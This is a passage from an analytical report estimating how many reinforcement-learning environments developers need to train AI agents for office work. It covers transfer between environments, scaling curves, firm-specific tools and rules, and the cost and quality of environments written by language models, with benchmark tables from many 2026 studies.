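The absolute gains on outside tasks overlap between the first two rows, so the transfer ratios differ mainly because the small models improved so much in their training environments. Training may also refine general habits in a large model that can already use office software, while a small model may mostly learn the rules of a game. But Hu and colleagues found no sign that larger models transfer better, although the largest they tested had 32 billion parameters. And when Mercor trained its two Qwen models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, on the same tasks,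 the smaller one carried more of its improvement over to the new harness and to Terminal-Bench. Mercor thinks this is probably because the smaller model had come to rely more on running code. The environment may matter more than the model's size, since Corecraft has the crowded records and long tasks that helped in the Meta experiments, but these studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

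A higher score on outside work also doesn't mean that the work no longer needs its own environment. After training on Corecraft, GLM 4.6 still failed about three quarters of Toolathlon. If the gain came from general habits such as checking results, a second environment that taught the same habits would probably add little, and the remaining failures would have more to do with unfamiliar programs and rules. The estimate therefore keeps the hosting test's clusters, which are based on shared programs and records, and treats wider clusters as an optimistic case. Experiments that vary the number of environments test that case more directly.

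### Worker ratings and freelance projects

Progress across the whole economy provides looser evidence. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found that success rises across tasks together. If every kind of work needed its own environment, one might instead expect success to jump in one task after another as developers trained on each. The paper's March version described a survey of more than 10,000 O\*NET tasks, but its results were based on about 3,000. The July version covers 6,648 tasks, with more than 60,000 ratings of work by 41 models.

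Workers with relevant experience rated each answer from 1 to 9, and a score of 7 or higher meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and across most job families. Across all models, success rates ranged only from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the survey covered only tasks that text could help with.

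Wide transfer would produce this pattern, but so could sudden jumps on individual tasks. A job family can contain hundreds of task statements, and if a few of them went from failure to success every month, the family's average would rise smoothly. The survey has about nine ratings per statement, spread over several models, which is too few to track statements individually. Its tasks also put all the necessary information in the prompt and asked for at most 700 words, so they didn't test whether a model could navigate unfamiliar software.

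The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects to test work with files and software. The best score on it rose more than sixteenfold in about a year.

| AI system | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

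The first four scores come from the Center for AI Safety and the last two from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The scores reflect changes in testing as well as in the models. For the runs that included Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project and added a second AI agent that criticized the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was normally $50 per project, but $150 for Fable 5.

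Improvement has also been less even than the worker ratings suggest. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, scores rose by 23 points on the Remote Labor Index and by 20 on a test of business workflows, but the rubric score on another test of office work rose by less than 5. This could be because Anthropic trained on some kinds of work and neglected others, but the tests also differ in difficulty, which could produce the same pattern.

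Neither the ratings nor the index isolates transfer, because developers keep their training mixes secret. A company with 50 environments and strong transfer could get the same scores as one with 5,000 environments and almost no transfer. The base models also improved over the same period through changes in size, initial training on text and reasoning methods, which could raise scores on many kinds of work without any new environments. To separate these causes, a developer would have to publish which kinds of work its training included and report gains on other kinds of work separately.

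## Reading how gains change as environments are added

A developer can measure how much variety helps by training copies of one model on different numbers of environments. One copy might train in 10 environments, another in 100 and a third in 1,000, all with the same method. The developer then tests every copy in the same set of environments, none of which were used in training. If scores stop rising after 100, training in the other 900 environments did little to improve performance in new ones.

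### Separating variety from practice

Each environment brings its own training tasks, so adding environments increases both the variety of training and the amount of practice. Suppose a builder has ten simulated offices with 200 training tasks each. A model trained in all ten gets ten times as much practice as one trained only in the payroll office, and either the practice or the variety could explain a better score. The builder can instead keep the total number of tasks the same, comparing a model trained on 2,000 payroll tasks with one trained on 200 tasks in each of the ten offices. This isolates the effect of variety, but the second model gets less practice in each office, which can make additional offices look less useful than they are.

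The question is older than language-model agents. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) trained agents on video games whose levels a program generated, so there were always new levels to test them on. Agents trained on only a few levels tended to do well on those and poorly on others. Each game's rules stayed the same across levels, so adding a level is more like giving an agent another company's records than putting it in a new kind of office.

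In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models. They wrote 400 problem generators, for tasks such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and set aside 50 for testing. They drew collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 generators from the rest, with each collection containing all the smaller ones. They trained four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on each collection under the same set-up. Larger collections consistently led to better scores on the 50 unseen generators. Since even one generator can produce unlimited problems, a shortage of problems can't explain the difference.

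A second experiment compared adding variety with continuing to train on old problems. One of the small models had stopped improving on a set of about 136,000 problems. Training it on all 400 generators raised its average on six outside benchmarks by 3.4 points, while continuing with the old problems raised it by 0.5 points and used more than three times as much computation.

These generators are much smaller than the environments in the estimate. They have no office software or company records, and the model only writes an answer, so each generator is closer to a distinct type of training task. The result is good evidence for the value of variety, but it only weakly informs an estimate of how many simulated offices a developer needs.

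The same is true of an experiment at Meta, described in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first increased the number of real programming problems from 25,000 to 81,000 and found little benefit. They then kept the total at 20,000 generated problems and varied the kind. They trained one model only to write programs, and split another's training equally between writing programs, predicting their output, working out their input and finding inputs that break them. The mixed training led to better results in mathematics, which neither model had been trained on. On programming, the mixed model was slightly less likely to succeed on a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts.

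### Which kind of variety counts

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured several kinds of variety on one scale. They trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, websites and apps. When they varied the number of environments or tasks, they kept the number of attempts in training the same. They fitted the results with

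**loss = K × D^(−α) + floor**

Here the loss is −ln(success rate), D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, and K is a constant. The floor is the loss that remains however large D becomes. The rest of the loss shrinks as D grows, and it shrinks faster when the exponent α is larger.

They also divided environments into worlds and structural variants. A new world is a different software project, app or website with its own contents. A structural variant keeps the same world but changes the tools, the data format or the grader. The last column of the table applies each exponent to a hypothetical model whose success rate starts at 30% and can reach at most 82%.

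| What the developer multiplies by ten | Exponent | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 0.44 | 57% |
| Structural variants | 0.28 | 48% |
| Training tasks | 0.26 | 47% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 38% |
| Contents only, such as a new problem in the same project | 0.07 | 35% |

The exponents come from different subjects, and He and colleagues claim only that their order is reliable, not their exact values. Environments as a whole ranked above tasks, and tasks above attempts, in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject. The effects of tasks and environments also depend on each other. Adding tasks hardly helped when a model had few environments.

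The most direct comparison held the number of programming environments at 64 and changed only their composition. The model solved 18.0% of tasks in unfamiliar projects after training on 64 variants of one software project, and 26.1% after training on eight variants of each of eight projects.

The estimate treats coding projects that use the same tools as one environment, while He and colleagues count each project as a world, which affects how their results apply to a count of environments. By analogy, a developer could probably get some of the benefit of new worlds by loading several companies' records into one payroll office, without raising the count.

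### From ten environments to two thousand

The longest published series comes from Renmin University and the Chinese company ByteDance. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to build 1,978 environments, each with a database on some theme and about ten tools for reading or changing it. They compared models trained on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 of these environments. The tests covered database work, web search, issuing commands over a long conversation, and airline customer service.

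The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Scores jumped between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500, then rose more slowly. The web search score rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for half of the increase in the average. The database score rose from 4.8% to 19.9%. A reader interested in airline service would therefore need a different curve from one interested in web search.

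The curve's score at zero environments matches that of the untrained Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the trained models imitated 40,000 solutions from a stronger model before starting RL. If the models in this series did the same, part of their gain over the untrained model came from imitation.

*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used far fewer environments. It built 85, with 842 tools in total, and repeated the training on random subsets of 50 and 75. Scores on a test of issuing commands rose with each increase for all three model sizes. The paper reports diminishing returns because scores rose more from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85.

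But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so even if every environment were equally useful, the first step would raise the score 2.5 times as much as the second. If each doubling of the number of environments added the same number of points to the score, the ratio would be 3.2. Only a ratio above 2.5 would suggest diminishing returns, and three data points this close together are a weak basis for any curve.

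Their comparison with other builders is more informative. They tested versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on three collections.

| Training collection | Environments | Training tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 29.2 |
| Agent World Model | 526 | 3,315 | 28.7 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 32.7 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 33.4 |

Training on the largest collection gave the worst result, slightly below no training. The table shows that one builder's curve can't be used to predict the gain from another builder's total. It doesn't show that fewer environments are better, because the collections also differ in their tasks and training methods. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the usual pattern within its own collection, where training on ten environments lowered performance, 100 raised it substantially and 526 raised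 it further.

### Extending the curve to 20,000

Building one environment for each O\*NET task statement would take nearly 20,000 environments, about ten times the most used in any of these studies. The series from Dong and colleagues is the best starting point for guessing what would happen at that scale, although their written results give average scores only for the smallest and largest numbers of environments. Two simple curves pass through both of those scores.

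The first is logarithmic. With n environments,

**score = 18.4 + 2.65 × ln(1 + n)**

The number 2.65 is the total gain of 20.1 points divided by ln(1,979). On this curve, every tenfold increase in the number of environments adds about six points, and the score never levels off.

The second curve approaches a ceiling:

**score = 18.4 + G × n ÷ (n + h)**

G is the largest possible gain, and h is the number of environments that produces half of it. One of the two data points fixes the starting score, and the other can't determine both G and h, so the analyst has to assume a value for one of them. For the curve to pass through a score of 38.5 at 1,978 environments, G must be 22.1 if h is 200, or 30.3 if h is 1,000.

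| Environments | Logarithmic | Ceiling, h = 200 | Ceiling, h = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| 100 | 30.6 | 25.8 | 21.2 |
| 500 | 34.9 | 34.2 | 28.5 |
| 1,978 | 38.5 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| 20,000 | 44.6 | 40.3 | 47.2 |

The logarithmic curve rises another 6.1 points over the next 18,000 environments, while the first ceiling curve rises only 1.8. A developer deciding whether to pay for those environments would therefore expect about three times as much improvement for the same money under the logarithmic curve. The second ceiling curve rises 8.7 points, more than the logarithmic one, although it must eventually level off. The assumed value of h therefore matters as much as the choice between the two forms.

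On all three curves, each additional environment adds less than the one before, so all three are consistent with smaller gains after 500 environments. Diminishing returns are therefore not evidence of a ceiling. An analyst looking for a ceiling should check whether each doubling of the number of environments adds fewer points than the previous doubling. Accurate scores at 100 and 500 environments would distinguish the three curves fairly well, and repeated runs would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

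He and colleagues tested an extrapolation. They used small runs to fit their recipe for dividing a training budget, then predicted the success rate of a run with four times the computation of the largest one. They predicted 51.7% and measured 51.3%. But their recipe increases the number of environments by a factor of only 1.6 when computation quadruples, so this result gives little reassurance about a tenfold increase in environments.

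### Why a curve might flatten

Later environments may repeat earlier ones. Dong and colleagues sorted theirs into 50 categories, so 500 environments would include about ten from each if they were evenly spread, and the next 1,500 would mostly add more examples from the same categories. The generator from He and colleagues had a firmer limit. It could produce only 384 structurally different variants, so any environments beyond that number would repeat an existing structure.

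A small model may also be unable to benefit from more environments. The tests that varied the number of environments used models with at most 14 billion parameters. In the main results from Dong and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 38.1% on database work, compared with 19.1% for the 8-billion-parameter one. ByteDance's much stronger Seed 2.0 averaged about 75% on the four tests used for the curve. The logarithmic curve would reach that score only at about 1.9 billion environments. Nobody has built that many, so the curve for a small model leaves out whatever made Seed 2.0 better.

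Too little practice in each environment could have the same effect. If a developer spreads a fixed number of tasks over more environments, the model may not practise in any of them long enough to learn its details. The main training run behind *Agent-World* used 5,000 RL tasks, an average of about 2.5 for each of the 1,978 environments. Tasks can also become too easy. When Zeng and colleagues kept problems easy, the model mastered them all and stopped learning, but it kept learning when the problems became harder as it improved.

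Most of these environments consist of a database and a set of commands, without the screens, long email threads and half-finished documents of an office. The tests often have the same form, so they favour the kinds of learning these environments provide. For example, the database test connects models to software through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, and many of the themes in *Agent-World* came from services that use it. The trained model also did better than the untrained one on programming and general reasoning, so it learned more than a test format. But the published curve doesn't include those subjects, and their curve may have a different shape.

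### New rules or new tasks

One explanation for why variety helps is that a model learns to adapt only when the rules change. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that more attempts and more tasks mainly improve performance in a fixed setting. To prepare a model for unfamiliar settings, they argue, developers should vary the actions available, their effects, what the model can observe, or the feedback it receives. In the payroll office, a new time-sheet error would be a new task. A payroll program that locks records after approval would change the rules, because a correction that used to work would now fail.

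Their definition also counts two environments as different only if a model could tell them apart by acting in them. Rewriting the payroll program in another programming language would not create a new environment.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* is a position paper with no training experiment, and the measurements from He and colleagues only partly support its argument. In mathematics, where all the environments shared one world, the exponent was 0.41 for structural changes and 0.26 for new tasks. Elsewhere, structural changes helped about as much as new tasks, and new worlds helped more than either. The exponent was 0.46 when only the software project varied. The tools can stay the same from one project to the next, so both unfamiliar contents and unfamiliar rules seem to matter.

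Zhang and colleagues accept that adding tasks may be enough when a model will always work under the same rules. A payroll bureau that uses one program for every client is close to that case. They also discuss the objection that a few carefully built environments may be worth more than many generated ones, and agree that expert work is often the fastest way to a good test. The comparison of three collections above doesn't test this objection, because software generated the environments in all three.

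### What the curves imply for the long tail

The two positions on the long tail differ on whether rare kinds of work need their own environments. Smaller gains after 500 environments seem at first to support the view that one environment can serve a large cluster. If a model gets most of its general skill from the first few hundred environments, the thousands of others would look unnecessary.

But a curve of this kind only measures improvement on the work in the test. Suppose the 1,500th environment simulates a court's filing system, and training in it teaches the model how that system rejects a bad date. A test on web search and airline bookings would show no gain. The curve would flatten if further environments were redundant, but it would also flatten if every rare duty had its own details to learn, so the flattening can't show whether rare duties need separate environments.

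The early part of the curve is more useful. If environments as broad as O\*NET's intermediate activities were enough, about 93 would cover the usable task statements. But scores rose markedly between 100 and 500 environments in one series, and between 100 and 526 in another, so 93 looks too low. That comparison is uncertain because a model may learn as much from one payroll office with five programs as from several databases with ten tools each. The results don't help to choose between the 590 environments implied by detailed activities and the 5,300 implied by individual statements.

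A more direct test would be to take a model already trained in 500 varied environments, train it further on a random half of a set of rare duties, and compare its gains on the two halves. Until somebody runs that test, the estimate still uses the clusters based on shared programs and records.

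## Allowing for each firm's own tools and context

Two payroll departments can do the same duty with different programs and under different rules, but O\*NET describes the duty only once. If a model needs practice at every firm's version of a duty, the number of environments grows by a factor of m, the firm multiplier in the formula. The size of m depends mostly on how much a model can learn about a firm by reading the firm's documents.

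### The same duty in two payroll departments

In this invented example, clerks at a restaurant group and a hospital both review time sheets and compute wages.

| Difference | Restaurant group | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Software | One small-business accounting program | Separate timekeeping and payroll programs |
| Configuration | Clerks can change hours until payday | Hours lock once a supervisor approves them |
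| Data | Lists staff by name | Lists staff by number and ward code |
| Written policy | Overtime starts after 40 hours a week | Overtime starts after eight hours a day |
| Unwritten custom | The owner expects a call about any overtime | Clerks do Ward 6 last because its supervisor sends late corrections |

An employee on $20 an hour who works four ten-hour days earns $800 at the restaurant group. At the hospital, eight of those hours count as overtime at time and a half, so the same week pays $880. A model that had trained only at the restaurant group might mistake the hospital's accurate figure for an error and change it.

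Some of these differences take much more work to build than others. A builder can handle different data by loading new records into the same environment, which doesn't raise the number of environments. A different payroll program means adding new software. Locked hours change which actions work, and a new overtime rule changes the right answer, so the grader has to change too. Unwritten custom is the hardest to include, because the builder has to learn it from somebody who worked at the firm.

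### From differences to a multiplier

Suppose payroll departments use three payroll programs, configure each in one of four ways, and follow one of five sets of pay rules. If practice with one combination didn't help with any other, the multiplier would be

**m = programs × configurations × sets of rules = 3 × 4 × 5 = 60**

But a new clerk can read the overtime policy on their first morning. If a model can do the same, it doesn't need a separate environment for each of the five sets of rules. The multiplier falls further if the model can also look up how the firm has configured its software, and approaches one if the model can learn an unfamiliar program from its manual.

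| What the model can learn on the job | Versions needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| The pay rules | 12 |
| The pay rules and the configuration | 3 |
| The pay rules, the configuration and the program | 1 |

A model might also learn each feature separately and then handle new combinations. In that case, five versions would be enough to include every program, configuration and set of rules at least once.

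Market share affects only how many programs need to be copied. Suppose one payroll program handles 50% of payroll clerks' wage bill, two others handle 20% and 15%, and ten small ones handle 1.5% each. Copying the three largest would cover 85% of the wage bill, but covering 95% would require copying seven of the small ones too. The shares should measure wages rather than customers, because a program used by a few large payroll bureaus may matter more than one with thousands of small buyers.

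Total coverage also falls when environments leave out software that some employers use. If environments cover 80% of pay by kind of work, and their programs match those of 85% of employers, they cover only 68% of pay unless skills transfer between programs. Differences between employers remain even where one product dominates, since two customers can configure it differently.

### Whether models can use a firm's rules

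ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage IT support and other internal requests, and each customer adds its own business rules. In research led by ServiceNow, Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, describe the effect of an action as

**next state ~ P(next state | current state, action, configuration)**

In payroll, the action might be changing an employee's hours, and the configuration determines whether the program accepts the change, recalculates overtime or alerts a supervisor. A model can learn these effects through practice if the configuration never changes, but otherwise it has to find out the current rules.

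Nair and colleagues asked models to predict which database fields an action would change and what the new values would be. They scored the overlap between the predicted and actual changes from 0 to 100.

| Model | Rules in the prompt | Model looks up the rules | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.8 | 32.1 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4 | 31.2 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.5 | 32.0 | 10.9 |
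| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.2 | 29.7 | 10.3 |

Looking up the rules gave these models about 70% of the benefit of having them in the prompt. The method also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for single actions from 32 to 44 on *World of Workflows* (2026), a benchmark that uses real ServiceNow systems. These results support a low multiplier, but scores near 40 show that having the right rules is far from enough. One rule often triggers another, and the models had to follow the whole chain.

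The researchers also fine-tuned smaller models on recorded actions from simulated companies. On test data from the same collection, Gemma-4-31B scored 91.6 and Qwen-3.6-27B scored 82.0. On a benchmark with unfamiliar database tables and rules, both scored about 40, only 3.3 and 1.5 points higher than without fine-tuning. A third model, Qwen-3.5-27B, scored ten points higher on that benchmark with fine-tuning than without it.

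The collection covered 64 companies, whose rules came from a catalog of 1,596 patterns. Nair and colleagues split the collection by company, so the models apparently got their high scores on companies that were new to them but had familiar kinds of rules. If so, builders should try to cover each kind of rule rather than each company. However, the experiment used only one platform, and the models learned by imitation rather than RL.

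In *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, Malay, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could act on a firm's policies. Their simulated company has 512 tools and 164 database tables, and experts wrote 1,150 tasks in areas such as human resources, IT support and email. In one task, the agent has to attach a help article to a customer's case. Company policy requires the label "suggested" if an automated search found the article, but the agent labeled it "resolution" and failed the task.

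The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 37.4% of tasks. Adding up to 15 irrelevant tools hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance, so a large choice of tools was not the main problem. A step-by-step plan from a human expert raised the same model's success on human resources tasks from 21.6% to 56.5%. The agents already had the relevant policies, and the plans explained how to apply them. Working out what a policy requires is a general skill, which a model could practise at one simulated firm and use at another.

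Newer models do better, but the problem remains. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5 led with 51%. Human resources (26%) and IT support (28%) were the hardest areas, and email (58%) was the easiest. The Artificial Analysis leaderboard now includes versions of GPT-6.2, but its top score is still 51.1%.

Firms also have their own names for things. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) describes Calendar Gym, which has more than 25 tools modeled on Google Calendar's and limits what each user can see. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), agents succeeded about 90% of the time when tasks gave each calendar's exact identifier, but about 40% of the time when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language.

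One of the tools lists a user's calendars, so an agent can often find the identifier by checking that list first. A phrase such as "the project calendar" refers to something different at every firm, but the habit of looking it up is useful at all of them. The drop is therefore weak evidence that each firm needs its own environment, and better evidence that training tasks should use the vague descriptions people use at work.

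### Changing the tools during training

A model can also rely too heavily on the tools it was trained with. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained two copies of a small Qwen model on simple address searches and calculations, one by imitation and one by RL. The RL copy did better when they replaced the tools' names with random labels, and when they changed a tool that multiplied by 0.5 to multiply by 0.1.

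Both copies did badly when the researchers reversed the required order of the tools, even though the instructions stated the new order. A payroll model could make the same mistake if it moved from a firm where supervisors approve hours before clerks compute pay to one where clerks compute pay first and supervisors then approve the amounts. Both copies also became less robust to some changes as training continued, so long practice at one firm could make a model worse at the next.

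Changes that wouldn't trouble a person can affect agents' performance too. *OpenApps* (2025) tested seven agents in six apps, including a calendar and a messenger, while varying the apps' appearance and contents. Success rates for many agents fluctuated by more than 50% between versions, and the average for one small model, Kimi-VL-3B, ranged from 63% to 4%. As *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out, these apps are simplified and don't copy real products, so the differences between real office programs could have larger or smaller effects.

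Robotics researchers have long dealt with a similar problem, since a robot trained in one exact simulation may fail in a real room. They use domain randomization, which varies features such as friction and mass at random during training. In the payroll office, the software could change the overtime rule, approval procedure and field names for each training task, and put the current rules in a staff handbook. A model that had memorized the rules from an earlier task would get the pay wrong, so training would reward reading the handbook.

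In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 3 billion parameters after replacing about 4,000 ordinary training examples with altered ones, which had typing errors, duplicate tools or misleading tool descriptions. They compared it with a model trained on the unaltered examples.

| Change during the test | Accuracy lost after ordinary training | Accuracy lost after randomized training |
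|---|---|---|
| Misleading tool names and descriptions | 45.0 points | 33.1 points |
| Temporary errors from the tools | 31.5 points | 23.1 points |

Temporary errors never appeared in the training data, but randomization still removed about 27% of the loss they caused. Zhou and colleagues think the model had learned to keep trying, since it less often gave up without making another tool call.

Training helped more when it included the kind of change being tested. Training only on other kinds of alterations raised accuracy on misleading descriptions from 18.8% to 23.0%, while a training set of the same size that included misleading descriptions raised it to 30.3%. Builders therefore can't vary just any feature and expect a model to adapt to every firm. The tests also involved single requests and faulty tools, whereas a hospital's overtime rule is legitimate and affects many steps.

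Lv and colleagues found that variation also helped with imitation. Reversing the order of the tools lowered performance by 28 points, but by only about 10 after the researchers added altered examples to the training data, even though they had not based the alterations on the changes in the test.

Randomization reduces the number of environments needed because the builder can turn configuration and pay rules into settings within one environment. With three payroll programs, the builder would need three versions of the office, each of which could produce all 20 combinations of configuration and rules.

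### Companies that train models on their own work

Some companies already train models for their own products. In the talk published by Sequoia Capital, Foody said Mercor was helping Harvey, which sells AI for legal work, build environments for its field. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its Composer model inside the editor. Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect, which sells tools for training models, uses Cursor as his main example in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*.

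His colleague Will Brown argues for training on a company's own work by comparing a brilliant newcomer with someone who has worked there for 30 years. He says long experience is "almost impossible to replicate in a short prompt". His argument is most convincing for unwritten customs, which a model can't look up, and less convincing for policies and configuration, which an agent can search while it works.

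Harvey and Cursor are weak evidence that every firm needs its own environment, because each sells to many customers. Cursor trains the model for one editor, which programmers at thousands of firms can use, so such training adds a version of the environment for each product rather than for each firm.

Company-specific training may also be an advantage rather than a necessity. Brown mentions lower running costs, and Hagemann says large AI developers have little incentive to make their models work well in rival coding products. Either would be a good reason for Cursor to train its own model even if a general one could do the work. Foody presents a company's own data as a way to stay ahead of competitors. Both Mercor and Prime Intellect profit when more companies train models.

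To test whether company-specific training is necessary, researchers could give a general model the company's documents, search tools and software, then compare it with a company-trained model on new tasks. If the general model did nearly as well, the extra training would be optional. Mercor's earlier experiments provide some support for using a general model, since the models they trained also improved in worlds they were not trained on.

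Firm-specific environments may be most needed for agents that must follow one organization's procedures very reliably. *RAISE* describes a system that simulates a particular workplace's tools, data formats, policies and user behavior, so the agent can learn from its mistakes without doing harm. A hospital might reasonably pay for this even if a general payroll model already got its payroll right most weeks.

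Companies may also build more environments than models need. Foody said a large part of Mercor's business is custom data that belongs to a single customer, while other customers share ready-made datasets. If five developers each ordered an exclusive environment simulating a payroll office, the industry would have five nearly identical environments. The estimate counts the environments one developer needs, so it leaves out this duplication.

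### How builders learn about real firms

Vendors' copies of commercial software leave out each customer's configuration. The lawyers who outline Mercor's legal environments supply more of the context, sometimes down to the file sizes, and AI models help write the contents. These environments can include customs that the lawyers remember, but they probably leave out habits the lawyers no longer notice.

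Real company records would be more accurate, but privacy rules restrict access to them. *EntWorld* (2026) therefore uses open-source business software, generating records and tasks for six applications from an analysis of their database structure and business logic. Anyone can inspect this software, but it doesn't include any particular firm's policies or customs.

Meta announced in April 2026 that a tool called the Model Capability Initiative would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its AI models, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Meta argued that models that help people with everyday computer tasks need real examples of how people do them. More than 1,500 people signed a worker petition against the program.

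By early June, Meta employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request. On June 22, Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* that Meta was pausing the program after it made sensitive data visible to the whole company.

Recordings can capture customs that no manual mentions, such as a clerk always leaving Ward 6 until last. But they don't include the clerk's reason, and they can't show what the software would have done if the clerk had clicked something else, so a builder would still need a working copy of the software to turn them into an environment. Recordings from one employer also show little about how customs differ at other employers.

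### The multiplier to use

The estimate uses a middle value of 3 for m, a low value of 1 and a high value of 12. These are judgements based on the payroll example, since nobody has measured the multiplier across occupations. The middle value assumes that builders copy the few most common programs and vary the configuration and rules within each copy. The low value assumes that a model can also learn an unfamiliar program on the job.

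The high value assumes that models can read written policies but still need practice with each configuration. This could happen where access controls hide the configuration, a limitation that Nair and colleagues acknowledge. The estimate excludes 60, the value if nothing transfers, because models in several of these experiments adapted to changed rules and tools. The true value will also vary between clusters, and is probably close to one for work done mostly in a word processor and higher for work in heavily customized business systems.

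## Counting what language models can generate

The scaling experiments with the most environments used environments that language models had written. A model can now write a small business program, fill it with records and set tasks in it for about a dollar. If these environments trained models as well as hand-built ones do, a developer could generate as many as the estimate required, and the exact number would hardly matter. So far the evidence supports this assumption for some parts of an environment but not for others.

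### How a model builds an environment

Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the 1,000 environments of *Agent World Model*. For a payroll program, their procedure would run like this:

1. The model chooses a scenario, such as payroll software for small restaurants. Wang and colleagues started from the names of 100 popular websites, had the model extend the list, and removed scenarios that were too similar or that involved only reading, such as news sites.
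2. It writes ten training tasks, before any software exists. A task about correcting an employee's hours tells the model that the program needs employees, time sheets and pay records.
3. It designs a database and adds records that make every task possible. The average environment has about 18 tables and 129 records.
4. It lists the tools an agent will need, such as one for looking up a time sheet, and then writes their code. The average is 35 tools and about 2,000 lines.
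5. It writes a grader for each task, which compares the database before and after an attempt. During training, GPT-5 reads that comparison together with the agent's actions and decides whether the agent finished the task.
6. The researchers' software runs each piece. If something fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.

The database, records and tool code each ran successfully about 87% of the time, and the whole process cost less than a dollar per environment. Step 6 tests only whether the software runs, so a builder has to let a capable model attempt the tasks to find out whether anyone can complete them.

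Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, test the software itself more thoroughly. They start from existing collections of tasks and have a model infer what kind of program each task belongs to. After a model has written the program, two agents check it. The first can't see the code and sends requests, some deliberately invalid, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. The second reads the code, the result and the changes to the data, and judges whether the tool behaved correctly. After 100 rounds, the researchers discard any environment with a pass rate below 85%, which leaves 191.

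Here the model fills the database first and derives the tasks from it, so no task involves, for example, cancelling an order that was never placed. To grade the agent, the model splits each task into conditions and writes a short program to check each one, and the score is the share of conditions the agent met.

Building and testing each environment cost $1.02, three quarters of it for the two checking agents. Each task cost about six cents. At those rates, the 191 environments and their roughly 7,000 tasks cost about $640, not counting discarded environments. Commissioning the same number of tasks at $1,000 each would cost about $7 million.

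### How many candidates survive

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 inspect 100 environments from each collection. The ranges give the two models' answers.

| Fault | *Agent World Model* | *EnvScaler* |
|---|---|---|
| Environments with at least one bug | 74–83% | 83–88% |
| Tasks that nobody could complete | 12–14% | 47–57% |

Most of the bugs in *Agent World Model* were minor, and only about 4% of training attempts hit an environment error. The high figure for *EnvScaler* comes from a rival group, while Song and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated their code highly. Both findings could be right, because Song and colleagues' two agents test one request at a time, and a task needs several to work together. In an environment that barely passed, handling 85% of requests correctly, five independent requests would all work only 44% of the time.

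Other builders report what share of their environments or tasks passed different tests. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that fewer than half the tasks in unchecked, model-written web environments were possible to complete. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a stricter filter, applied to 14,399 command-line environments. GPT-5.4 looked for faults using a rubric, and a capable agent then tried to solve the tasks that passed. About 3,500 environments remained. For *LEGO-RL* (2026), simple rules cut 36,884 coding tasks to 22,806 before a further difficulty test.

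The largest collection, *POSEIDON* (October 2026), has 97,659 environments for scientific work. Its pipeline built them from published code and repaired those that failed a check. Three researchers with PhDs reviewed a random sample of 600 tasks.

| Candidates | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in model-written web environments | Some sequence of actions completes the task | 49% |
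| Command-line environments | No serious fault, and a capable agent can solve it | 24% |
| Coding tasks | Rules on validity, variety and complexity | 62% |
| Scientific tasks that had passed automated checks | All three reviewers approve | 95.5% |

The last figure measures how good the automated checks were, since the reviewers never saw the rejects. The 24% excludes command-line environments that were sound but too hard for the agent. A stronger model might learn from those, so the survival rate depends on the model as well as the generator.

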